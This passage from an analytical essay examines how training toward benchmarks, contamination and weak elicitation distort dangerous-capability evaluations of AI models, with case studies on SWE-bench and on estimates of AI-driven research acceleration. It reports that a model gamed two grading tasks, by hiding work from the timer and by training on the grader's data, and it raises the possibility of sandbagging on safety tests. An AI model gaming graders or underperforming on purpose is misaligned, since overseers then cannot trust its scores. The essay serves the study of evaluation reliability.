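where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *α* determines how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. For a domain index, Epoch AI keeps the difficulty and steepness of each test from the general index but estimates the model's ability again, using only the tests in that domain. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well at mathematics as a typical model with an overall score of 160.

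Suppose models A and B both have a general score of 155, calculated as the average of a coding index and a biology index. Model A, from a company that focuses on programmers, has 160 in coding and 150 in biology. Model B has the reverse. Both take a biology test with a difficulty of 155, an *α* of 0.1 and a canary threshold of 50%. By the formula, A scores 38% and B scores 62%, so only B crosses the threshold, even though their general scores are the same.

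The best general score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the ten-point gap between A and B in biology equals almost nine months of progress. Someone who knew only the general scores would expect the same biology result from both models, and would be off by about four months for each, in opposite directions.

A gap like this would barely show up in the statistics behind the objection. Suppose developers released many models over three and a half years while general ability rose at the same pace, and half of the models leaned toward coding like A and half toward biology like B. The first component would still explain about 89% of the variance in the two indices. A dominant general factor can therefore coexist with gaps of many months between domains.

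Real models are sometimes better or worse at particular skills than their general scores suggest. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models outperformed their general scores in software engineering in most generations, including recent ones, which is unlikely to be chance. The models did worse in mathematics, but that gap may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were within one point of their general scores. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities.

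These departures weaken the objection, but it is still true that a lack of customers won't hold a capability back for long. In the example, model A's successors would reach B's level in biology within nine months even if nobody at the company thought about biology. Whether developers aim at an ability probably changes when a danger arrives by months, and has much less effect on whether it arrives. But a warning is supposed to give months of notice, so a difference of that size is still worth measuring.

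### The missing series

To measure it, researchers would need biology and coding scores for the same models, with dates and on comparable scales. Epoch AI's domain indices can't provide these. Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as its general index, so they can show that a model or company is unusually good at something, but not that coding has improved faster than mathematics over several years. Epoch does not describe a biology index. It had to add 34 benchmarks to build its cyber index because its general collection contained almost no cyber tests.

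*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* tracks 27 models on eight biology tests over three years. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, now has a larger collection, with more than a dozen measures and models from nine companies. SecureBio said when it announced the public dashboard for these scores that it runs every evaluation with identical settings, which removes one common reason published scores differ. Its Bio Capabilities Index uses the same method as Epoch's general index.

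SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* charts AI capabilities in biology and cyber, and argues that biology will probably go through the same kind of jump that Mythos Preview brought in cyber. This may well happen, but the chart is weak evidence for it, because two abilities that improve over the same years will correlate even if neither affects the other. A better test would be whether models that did unusually well in cyber for their release date also did unusually well in biology.

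Refusals make it harder to compare progress in biology and coding. SecureBio notes that some newer models score lower than older ones in the same family because their developers have trained or filtered them to refuse risky biology questions. Coding tests hardly have this problem, so counting refusals as wrong answers will make biology seem to lag further behind coding than it does. Old questions can also hide changes. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in these tests no longer provide information about new models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks. An average over all the questions could therefore stay almost flat while models improve at the tasks that matter most.

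The most informative comparison would be between successive models from one company. If a release aimed at programmers raised the coding score well above its trend while the biology score stayed on trend, the target would clearly matter. If biology jumped too, the objection that all capabilities rise together would be much stronger. The upgrade from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex fits the first pattern, with a large gain in command-line work and none in biology, but it is one case. A few dozen such pairs would probably be enough to tell, if developers tested versions without refusals and said what they had trained each model to do.

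## How does training toward a capability change what its test score tells?

Suppose two models get the same score on a hacking test, just above its canary threshold. One developer spent a year training its model to find flaws in real software. That model's score accurately reflects its ability, but anyone who knew about the training would have expected it. The other developer trained its model on puzzles that closely resemble the test, so that model may not be good at much else.

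When a developer trains a model on a dangerous ability, its test score rises because the model has become more dangerous. Training on the test itself makes the score overstate the ability, and in the worst case the ability doesn't improve at all. A developer may do both at once, and nobody can tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

### Cramming for the exam

The crudest way to train on a test is to use its own questions and answers, which is called contamination. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers deliberately trained small, old language models on nine public tests and then tried each model on a tenth. The T5 models did well on the nine and much worse on the tenth. Contamination can also happen by accident, because popular tests are widely available online. Most developers neither track nor disclose it, according to the *International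 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

A developer can also train on the test task, by having the model practice similar questions in a similar format. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found that this badly distorts comparisons between models, though they do not consider it malpractice. They compared 56 models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. For the same amount of computing in initial training, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. After the researchers gave every model the same practice on similar questions from other sources, the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests.

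The newer models had apparently learned to take multiple-choice tests, and memorized answers probably don't explain their lead. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no clear advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format.

The older models gained the most from practice, and some went from chance to well above it. Practice on questions from other tests can't have taught them much law or medicine, so it presumably brought out knowledge they already had. In a test for a dangerous capability, the score after practice would then be more accurate, because a thief who copied the model could give it the same practice. Practice can therefore inflate a score or correct one that was too low, depending on whether the real harmful task resembles the test.

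In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), Hardt compares the problem to an exam in which a worse student has crammed harder than a better one. He also notes that in image recognition, the rankings of models stayed largely the same from one dataset to another, but their scores did not. This makes canary thresholds less reliable, because they are absolute scores.

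### Goodhart's law

The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines the effect more exactly, as a collapse, caused by optimization, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. Here the proxy is a test score, and the "goal" is the dangerous ability, which testers want to measure whether or not anyone wants more of it. Several of the paper's variants apply to this case.

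The mildest distortion comes from selecting a model by its test score. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score. If the versions' real abilities and the test's random errors each have a standard deviation of 3 points, the released version will typically score about 8 points above the average version, but only about 4 of those points will reflect real ability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this distortion is the easiest to correct, since anyone who knows the size of the errors can adjust for them.

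A second variant, which Manheim and Garrabrant call shared cause intervention, can arise even when developers train only on the ability. Their example is a teacher whose students take two tests, with scores that are correlated partly because some students are better at taking tests in general. If the teacher trains everybody in test taking, that difference shrinks, and a student's score on one test predicts less about the other. Coding ability plays a similar role in cyber, since it raises both hacking scores and the ability to carry out real attacks. Once every developer has raised coding ability as far as it can, the remaining differences in hacking scores will come more from other things, including noise. The scores then become a worse guide to which of the leading models is most dangerous, even though the danger has risen.

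Contamination, in which test answers leak into the training data, is a form of metric manipulation. Somebody changes the measure directly without affecting what it is meant to measure, as when a teacher alters grades. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, selecting for high scores only weakens the measure. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, the correlation between the measure and the goal turns negative among the top scorers. Leaked answers could cause such errors, because one leak can lift a weak model from 20% to 100%. The models with the highest scores might then be less capable than the ones just below them.

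Finally, buyers who choose models by their benchmark scores give developers a reason to raise the scores by whatever means is easiest. This resembles the cobra effect, named after a story in which British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. A dangerous-capability evaluation also creates the opposite incentive, because a high score brings expensive safeguards. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) raises the possibility that developers might train models to underperform on such tests. Developers have both incentives in cyber, where hacking scores now appear on product pages, but a developer with nothing to sell in biology has only the incentive to score low.

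### How far an alarm should move a reader

How much a test result should change a reader's mind depends on its likelihood ratio. This is the chance of getting the result if the model is dangerous, divided by the chance of getting it if the model is safe. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\text{odds of danger after the result} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

where the odds are the chance that the model is dangerous divided by the chance that it isn't. A ratio of 1 should change nobody's mind.

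The numbers in this example are invented. Before testing, a reader thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, meaning above the capability threshold. An ordinary test gives an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so the likelihood ratio of an alarm is 8. Out of 100 such models, 16 of the 20 dangerous ones and 8 of the 80 safe ones set off the alarm. A model that sets off the alarm therefore has a 67% chance of being dangerous (16 out of 24), and a model that doesn't has a 5% chance (4 out of 76).

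Suppose developers train toward the test and elicit fully. The test then flags 98% of dangerous models, because the testers draw out nearly everything a model can do. It also flags half of the safe ones, because training toward the test has raised their scores. A weakly elicited test flags only half of the dangerous models, but few safe models score high enough to be flagged.

| Test | Alarm if dangerous | Alarm if safe | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after no alarm |
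|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| Trained toward, fully elicited | 98% | 50% | 33% | 1% |
| Weakly elicited | 50% | 5% | 71% | 12% |

On these numbers, the incentives around a marketed capability make an alarm weaker evidence and an all-clear stronger evidence. Weak elicitation has the opposite effect. The strong all-clear is also the less common result, since about 60% of all models would set off the trained-toward test, compared with only 14% for the weakly elicited one.

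Starting at 20% for every test is a bit unfair, because a developer that is trying to build an ability is more likely to end up with it. If the reader starts at 50% for the trained-toward test, an alarm raises the estimate to 66%, almost the same as after an alarm from the ordinary test. But the alarm adds only 16 points, compared with 47 for the ordinary test, and most of the 66% comes from knowing what the developer was trying to do. (From the same 50%, an alarm from the ordinary test would have raised the estimate to 89%.) No alarm would change the estimate more, lowering it from 50% to 4%.

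When a developer is choosing safeguards, the final probability matters more than how much the test changed it. A developer that would add filters at a probability of 60% should add them after either alarm. The size of the change is the test's warning value, which matters when deciding whether a different test is worth paying for.

### Who tries hardest on which test?

Elicitation can greatly change a model's score. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites work by Glazunov and Brand, who raised performance on a cyber benchmark by up to 20 times, partly by letting the model use tools and reason step by step. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR has found that elicitation matters much more than model version on some agentic tasks.

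A model's test score also depends on its budget, though a larger budget doesn't always raise the score. In *CT0* (2026), one model had five steps for each part of a hacking test and ran out of steps without an answer on 117 of 171 parts. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on the Cybench hacking puzzles rises unevenly with spending, but that extra spending brought no meaningful improvement on a test of defensive security work.

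Sellers of coding agents have to do much of this work anyway. Their products need good tools, long budgets and ways to recover from mistakes, and a developer that left these out of its published tests would look worse than its rivals. Customers then find more ways to improve the results, at no cost to the developer. AI companies have long used flattering test conditions in their marketing. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* describes how companies skew their model reports this way, but cautions that exaggeration isn't always deliberate, since performance is hard to measure.

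No customers would complain if a test made a model look weak at harmful biology. Eliciting that capability well requires biologists, long runs and a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and if it succeeds, the company may have to add safeguards that delay a launch. So a company could stop testing early even without bad intentions. The Google DeepMind paper recommends about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would make, but notes that how much is enough is still an open question.

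The published evidence only partly fits this story. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that all three did poorly at listing elicitation conditions in detail, among other things. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 50% for justifying that its elicitation would match attackers' efforts. The framework listed suitable methods but did not show that they were enough. These reporting gaps don't prove that the testing itself was poor.

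The clearest examples of weak elicitation come from AI research, which developers very much want their models to be good at. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, notes that Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic said that the scores were not directly comparable, but the gap of 0.30 is ten times the difference between Sonnet 3.6 and its successor in Anthropic's own testing. Google DeepMind reported about 0.15 on its only AI research test and later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, which raised it to about 0.72. The size of that increase gives some reason to doubt the company's later view that outsiders are unlikely to try significantly harder than it does in this domain.

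Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, since outsiders can't see enough to compare systematically, but they still count against the simplest version of the incentive story. One explanation is that different people tune the coding product and run the safety tests, so a company can be excellent at elicitation without its safety team benefiting. Where a score will appear may matter more than which skill it measures, because developers have a strong reason to maximize a score in a launch post and much less reason to maximize one in a safety report.

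Biology also provides a good counterexample. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic used a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards in a trial of virology protocols. The trial compared people using that version with people using Opus 4.6 and people with no AI help. This was a serious effort to measure a danger, even though the company had no such product to sell.

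None of these works compares one developer's effort in cyber with its effort in biology. A table of token budgets, attempts per task and hours of expert help for each domain would do much to show whether the incentive matters in practice.

### Late alarms and false ones

Weak elicitation also makes alarms late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, put danger on a single scale and estimate a model's level as the highest one that any test has detected. If the true level is *y* and the threshold is *y\**, then with equally sensitive tests along the whole scale, their formula for the chance of an alarm becomes

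$$P(\text{alarm}) = 1 - e^{-r(y - y^*)}$$

where *r* is the sensitivity of the tests. The chance is zero at the moment when a model reaches the threshold and grows as models move past it. With *r* = 1, a model one unit past the threshold sets off the alarm 63% of the time. With *r* = 0.5, it does so 39% of the time. The estimate trails the true level by about 1/*r* units on average, so halving the sensitivity doubles the gap. Bova and colleagues name competition between developers as one cause of such failures, because it can stop the companies from building up good tests or from acting on them.

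In this model, a system always fails tests for dangers beyond its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. Advice on using test results is often based on the same assumption. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls a developer's evaluation a lower bound on what a model can do, and *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results that way and keeping a safety margin. This is sensible when the main worry is weak elicitation. But when developers train on the test, a model can learn to pass it without having the dangerous capability it is meant to measure, so the score is a lower bound on little besides the model's ability to take the test.

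### When the results reverse

The invented example assumed both training on the test, which causes false alarms, and full elicitation, which prevents missed dangers. Either can occur without the other, so the table below changes one assumption at a time, again starting from a 20% chance of danger.

| Changed assumption | Alarm if dangerous | Alarm if safe | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after no alarm |
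|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained toward, but practice causes no extra false alarms | 98% | 10% | 71% | 0.6% |
| Trained toward, but the test misses more dangers | 85% | 50% | 30% | 7% |
| Weakly elicited, but false alarms stay at the ordinary rate | 50% | 10% | 56% | 12% |

The first row could result from private test questions. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, recommended keeping tests secure so that developers can't game them. Ideally, the developer would not know exactly which tests an outside evaluator runs. Such a test would be more informative than the ordinary one whether or not it raised an alarm. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes new capability benchmarks as regularly gamed. Even when the questions are secret, a developer that knows a test consists of capture-the-flag puzzles can train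 its model on thousands of similar ones.

If training on hacking makes models better at real attacks and not just at the test, there is no reason to expect more false alarms, but a model is more likely to be dangerous before it is tested. An alarm would raise a 50% probability of danger to 91%, and a 90% probability to 99%. In the second case the alarm is almost certainly right, but it adds little to what the reader already knew. If the test detects 98% of dangerous models, an alarm from a model trained toward the capability is weaker evidence than an ordinary alarm only if more than about 12% of safe models set it off.

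The second row shows that the all-clear is strong only when detection is nearly perfect. At 85% detection, the test is worse than the ordinary one whether or not it finds the capability. Even the best elicitation can't reveal a skill that the test doesn't cover, such as a new method of attack. Song and colleagues wrote in 2025 that current tests were generally not sufficient to rule out a harmful capability, so a 98% detection rate is probably optimistic.

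The strength of an alarm from a weakly elicited test also depends on weak elicitation suppressing false alarms about as much as true ones. The test loses its advantage over the ordinary one once more than about 6% of safe models set it off. That may well happen with a knowledge quiz, because a model can recall facts about viruses without much help from the testers, whether or not it could guide somebody through the work.

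The most important unknown for marketed capabilities is therefore how many safe models a test flags as dangerous. The 50% in the example is not an estimate for cyber, where coding practice seems to carry over to writing working exploits against a real browser. But at least one prominent coding benchmark lost its value after developers competed on it, so the rate is unlikely to be negligible everywhere. Testers could estimate it by giving models that pass a hacking test realistic targets that no developer has seen, and counting how many fail.

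## What happened to coding and AI-research tests once developers competed on them?

SWE-bench Verified, probably the best-known test of AI programming, began as a test for a dangerous capability. OpenAI released it in August 2024 to help judge whether its models were becoming able to act on their own. Developers soon began publishing their models' scores to promote new releases. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using it because higher scores no longer meant better programming.

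### From danger test to launch metric

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, tests whether a model can fix problems that were already repaired in twelve open-source Python projects. The model gets a problem report and the code from before the original repair, and has to write a fix. The fix must pass two sets of hidden tests. One set failed before the original repair and passed after it, and the other checks that the rest of the software still works.

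OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains why the company wanted a cleaner version of SWE-bench. At the time, OpenAI's safety framework had a risk category called Model Autonomy, and completing software engineering tasks unaided was a key component of its "Medium" level. Some SWE-bench tasks were close to impossible, so models looked less capable than they were. OpenAI had 93 programmers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each task, and dropped any task in which at least one reviewer saw a serious problem. That removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 from the rest. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original test and 33.2% on the new version.

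At this stage OpenAI worried mainly about missing a danger. But it also warned that the tasks came from public code and were probably in the internet text used to train models.

A score on real bug fixes was useful to companies selling coding agents, and SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of model launches. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. By then, OpenAI's framework no longer included Model Autonomy, the category OpenAI had built the test for.

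### The audit

The slow progress near 80% made OpenAI wonder whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company had at least six experienced engineers check each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required details the problem report never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to build.

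One of the flawed tasks concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user had complained that it ignored type hints, which are notes programmers add to specify what kind of data a variable holds. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name. A model can make the type hints appear correctly and still fail if it gives its function a different name, because the tests crash before checking anything.

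A model that has seen the original repair knows the name. Flaws like this therefore reward contamination, and OpenAI first noticed the effect in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in half a year. (Earlier models may have solved some of them too, so memory doesn't necessarily explain the whole gain.)

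OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to try different approaches. For some tasks, each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem report. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. These results show that contamination affected models from all three developers, but OpenAI published only examples and didn't say how many tasks each model could recall, so it's unclear how much contamination raised any model's score.

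OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. Anthropic still included the benchmark in its April system card for Mythos Preview, along with a discussion of contamination.

### The successor

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The same kind of questioning had revealed fewer and milder cases of contamination in it, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Then the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents working with a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

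That estimate is hard to reconcile with the scores unless models were passing many broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task but no broken ones scores 70%, so a model at 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. But the engineers named this as the main problem in only 9.4% of the benchmark, and by their own count of broken tasks, the top model must have passed broken tasks worth at least 14 points.

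So roughly five points, and probably more, came from tasks where the model had to guess something the instructions left out or got wrong. A model could guess well because it has learned the usual conventions of such projects, because it has seen the original change, or because it has practiced on thousands of similar tasks. Only the first of these would help much with a customer's own code.

### How much of this did competition cause?

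The bad tests had causes other than competition. Programmers wrote most of them years before developers competed on them, to check one particular change to their own software, and OpenAI's 2024 review missed many of the problems. Flawed tests did little harm while models were weak. When GPT-4o failed 334 of the 500 tasks, the 82 flawed ones could account for at most a quarter of its failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails only about 96, and most of those could be flawed tasks. Any steady progress in coding would eventually have brought models to that point, though competition presumably brought them there sooner.

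Most of the contamination probably comes from public data. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, reported that nearly half the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django, and that half of them date from 2020 or earlier. A developer that collected public code for training would have taken in the problems and their solutions without trying to, and this would have happened even with a test that nobody advertised.

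Competition shows most clearly in the scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. Claude 3.7 scored 62.3% with one scaffold and 70.2% with a custom one. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported 57.6% for a model that scored 33% in Brand and Denain's setup. Brand and Denain noted that developers tune their models to some scaffolds more than others. This effort is partly welcome in a danger test because it helps elicit what a model can do. It misleads only if the gain disappears outside bug fixes in these twelve projects.

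Competition could do the most damage by leading developers to train on large numbers of tasks in the benchmark's format. Public datasets of problem reports and repairs would make this easy, but OpenAI's audits did not look for it, and there is no direct evidence of how much it happened. SWE-bench Pro offers a way to check because some of its tasks come from private code. If models do much worse on the private tasks than on equally hard public ones, contamination is the main problem. If they do well on both but badly on ordinary work inside companies, training to the format is more likely.

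Even so, the rise in scores reflected a real gain in ability. Brand and Denain argued in 2025 that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models could fix small and medium problems in Python code by themselves, and models can now do a good deal more than that. But even with perfect tests and no leaks, SWE-bench Verified could not have measured the long unsupervised work that makes autonomy dangerous, because about 90% of its tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. It could show that models had passed a fairly low bar, but not how far above it they were.

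### When the developer is its own customer

Tests of how well a model speeds up AI research lasted no longer than coding tests, even though developers have less need to advertise their scores on them. A model with this ability is worth most to the company that trained it. This suggests that competition on published scores isn't the only thing that makes tests stop being useful.

Anthropic used an internal set of research tasks to rule out danger, since a model that failed them presumably lacked skills it would need to speed up research substantially. Mythos Preview beat top human performance on all of them, as the models just before it had done. On one task, which asks the model to make low-level code run faster, it achieved a speed-up of 399 times. Anthropic treats 300 times as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. It concluded that the set no longer provided evidence that a model was short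 of the threshold. General progress in coding was enough to saturate the tests, meaning that the best models scored too high for the tests to tell them apart.

Mythos Preview also found two new ways to cheat. On a task to speed up language model training, it moved the work to a part of the program that was not timed. On a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic threw out those runs.

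### How Anthropic judged Mythos Preview

Models cross Anthropic's threshold for AI research if they could replace its research staff or have doubled the pace of progress. With the tasks saturated, the company looked for a change in pace directly. It built its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and plotted the score of each Claude model that set a new high. It then split the line at a chosen date and compared the two parts:

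$$\text{slope ratio} = \frac{\text{points gained per year after the split}}{\text{points gained per year before it}}$$

A ratio of 2 means that the rate of progress has doubled. Anthropic tried three dates and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The range is wide partly because so few models set new highs. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy to measure Mythos Preview's score precisely, so merging hundreds of tests into one index only partly solves the problem of saturation.

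The highest of those ratios appeared to be well above the threshold, but Anthropic decided for several reasons that the model had not crossed it. It interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they said they had made them without significant help from AI. Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times that uplift, because experiments also need computing power. Several early claims that the model had made a major discovery on its own proved to be overstated when Anthropic investigated them.

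The remaining reason is that the index can't show what a model does for research until researchers have used it to build later models. Any speed-up that went into Mythos Preview came from its predecessors. Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the system card came out. If an index normally rises 14 points a year and a new model doubles that pace from its first day in use, the doubling adds about 1.6 points in six weeks, and even that becomes visible only when the next model is ready for testing. The difference would take six months to reach seven points, which would be much easier to see.

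The most significant factor in the decision was the view of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who judged from using Mythos Preview and talking to employees that it was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. A survey of 18 staff supported this judgment. One thought the model could already stand in for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

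Such surveys deserve caution. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of automating research. It objected to the staff survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR accepted the conclusion, but mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests. It asked Anthropic for more leading indicators.

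Outside evaluators were also running out of sufficiently hard tests. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on what the model could do. Its September review of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own (METR, 2026).

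### Is AI speeding up AI research?

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the 80% estimate on trust.

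The first claim rests largely on Anthropic's index, which gave a ratio of 1.9. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) relays two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or other companies' models may be more closely tuned to benchmarks. If the second explanation is right, competition over launch metrics is now distorting the trend line that was supposed to replace individual tests.

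Models could double the pace without being able to replace researchers, because a model that needs supervision on every project can still speed up a team a great deal if it runs experiments all night. Either doubling the pace or replacing researchers would be enough to cross Anthropic's threshold, and the evidence for a doubled pace is now much stronger than the evidence for replacement.

### How the newest system cards decide

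In its September 1 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low because the model was still well below the company's human researchers and engineers, and because its contribution to the pace of research was "in line with current trends". The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because if AI has made the trend steeper, a model can be on trend while progress runs at twice its old speed.

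The policy that took effect in July deals with this by fixing the baseline. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

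The conclusion has changed less than the numbers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), collects the estimates from later system cards.

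| Time in 2026 | Evidence | Estimated pace against the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview card | 1.86 to 4.3 times |
| August | One of Anthropic's leading indicators, as METR calculated it | 1.97 times |
| Late September | Opus 5.5 card | At least 1.5 times |
| Autumn | Haiku card | About 1.7 times |
| November | METR's assessment | 1.9 times |

The estimates have been so close to the threshold of two that a small change in method decides whether they fall above or below it. They come from different data and methods, so they don't show that the pace fell and then rose again. The system card for Mythos 5.2, published four days after METR's assessment, again did not place the model over the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts Anthropic's other risk judgments, at least tentatively, but objects to this one.

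METR's contribution to that card shows how slowly evidence becomes available. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable results, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. It wrote this on September 23, before it finished the larger assessment, and referred readers to that assessment for its broader view.

### Do the replacements warn earlier?

The advantage of staff judgment over a test is that it can't be saturated. Researchers who use a model all day notice poor taste and careless checking that no benchmark covers. But they describe what the model does for them now, so at best they can recognize a danger as it arrives. They also work for the company that has to decide whether to call it a danger.

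Productivity records move faster than the index, since a survey can go out in the first week. The difficulty is in turning them into a pace of progress. Suppose the pace rises as some power of the uplift that staff report:

$$\text{progress multiplier} = (\text{uplift})^{k}$$

In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would need an uplift of roughly 40 times, which makes *k* about 0.19. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about 10 times, which makes *k* about 0.30. In an informal survey, Anthropic staff now report an uplift of about 12 times. That means progress is 1.6 times as fast with the first value of *k* and 2.1 times as fast with the second, so whether Anthropic has passed the doubling threshold depends on the value of *k*. Nobody has measured *k* well, and METR's earlier research found that people are bad at estimating their own speed-up.

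The trend line gave an early sign. Anthropic saw it bend in April, seven months before METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, which fits what Anthropic's interviews found. The trend line therefore showed the faster pace correctly, but it was probably too early to name AI as the cause. A reader in April couldn't tell whether AI would become the main cause, and Anthropic could reasonably attribute the bend to something else. Outsiders have even less to go on because, as Mowshowitz points out, the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting acceleration. The lasting acceleration is clear only when the company's unreleased models are included.

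So far, the replacements have given late warnings. Anthropic meant its early-warning threshold to be crossed at the start of a feedback loop, before progress became extremely fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months later.

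A developer could measure a new model's own contribution to research by experiment, without waiting for the next model. For the first month after the new model arrives, it could let a random half of its research projects use it and keep the other half on the previous model, then compare how much progress each group made. No developer has announced such a trial, probably because it would withhold the best tool from half the company's researchers while it competes with other developers.

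## How much warning did cyber tests give?

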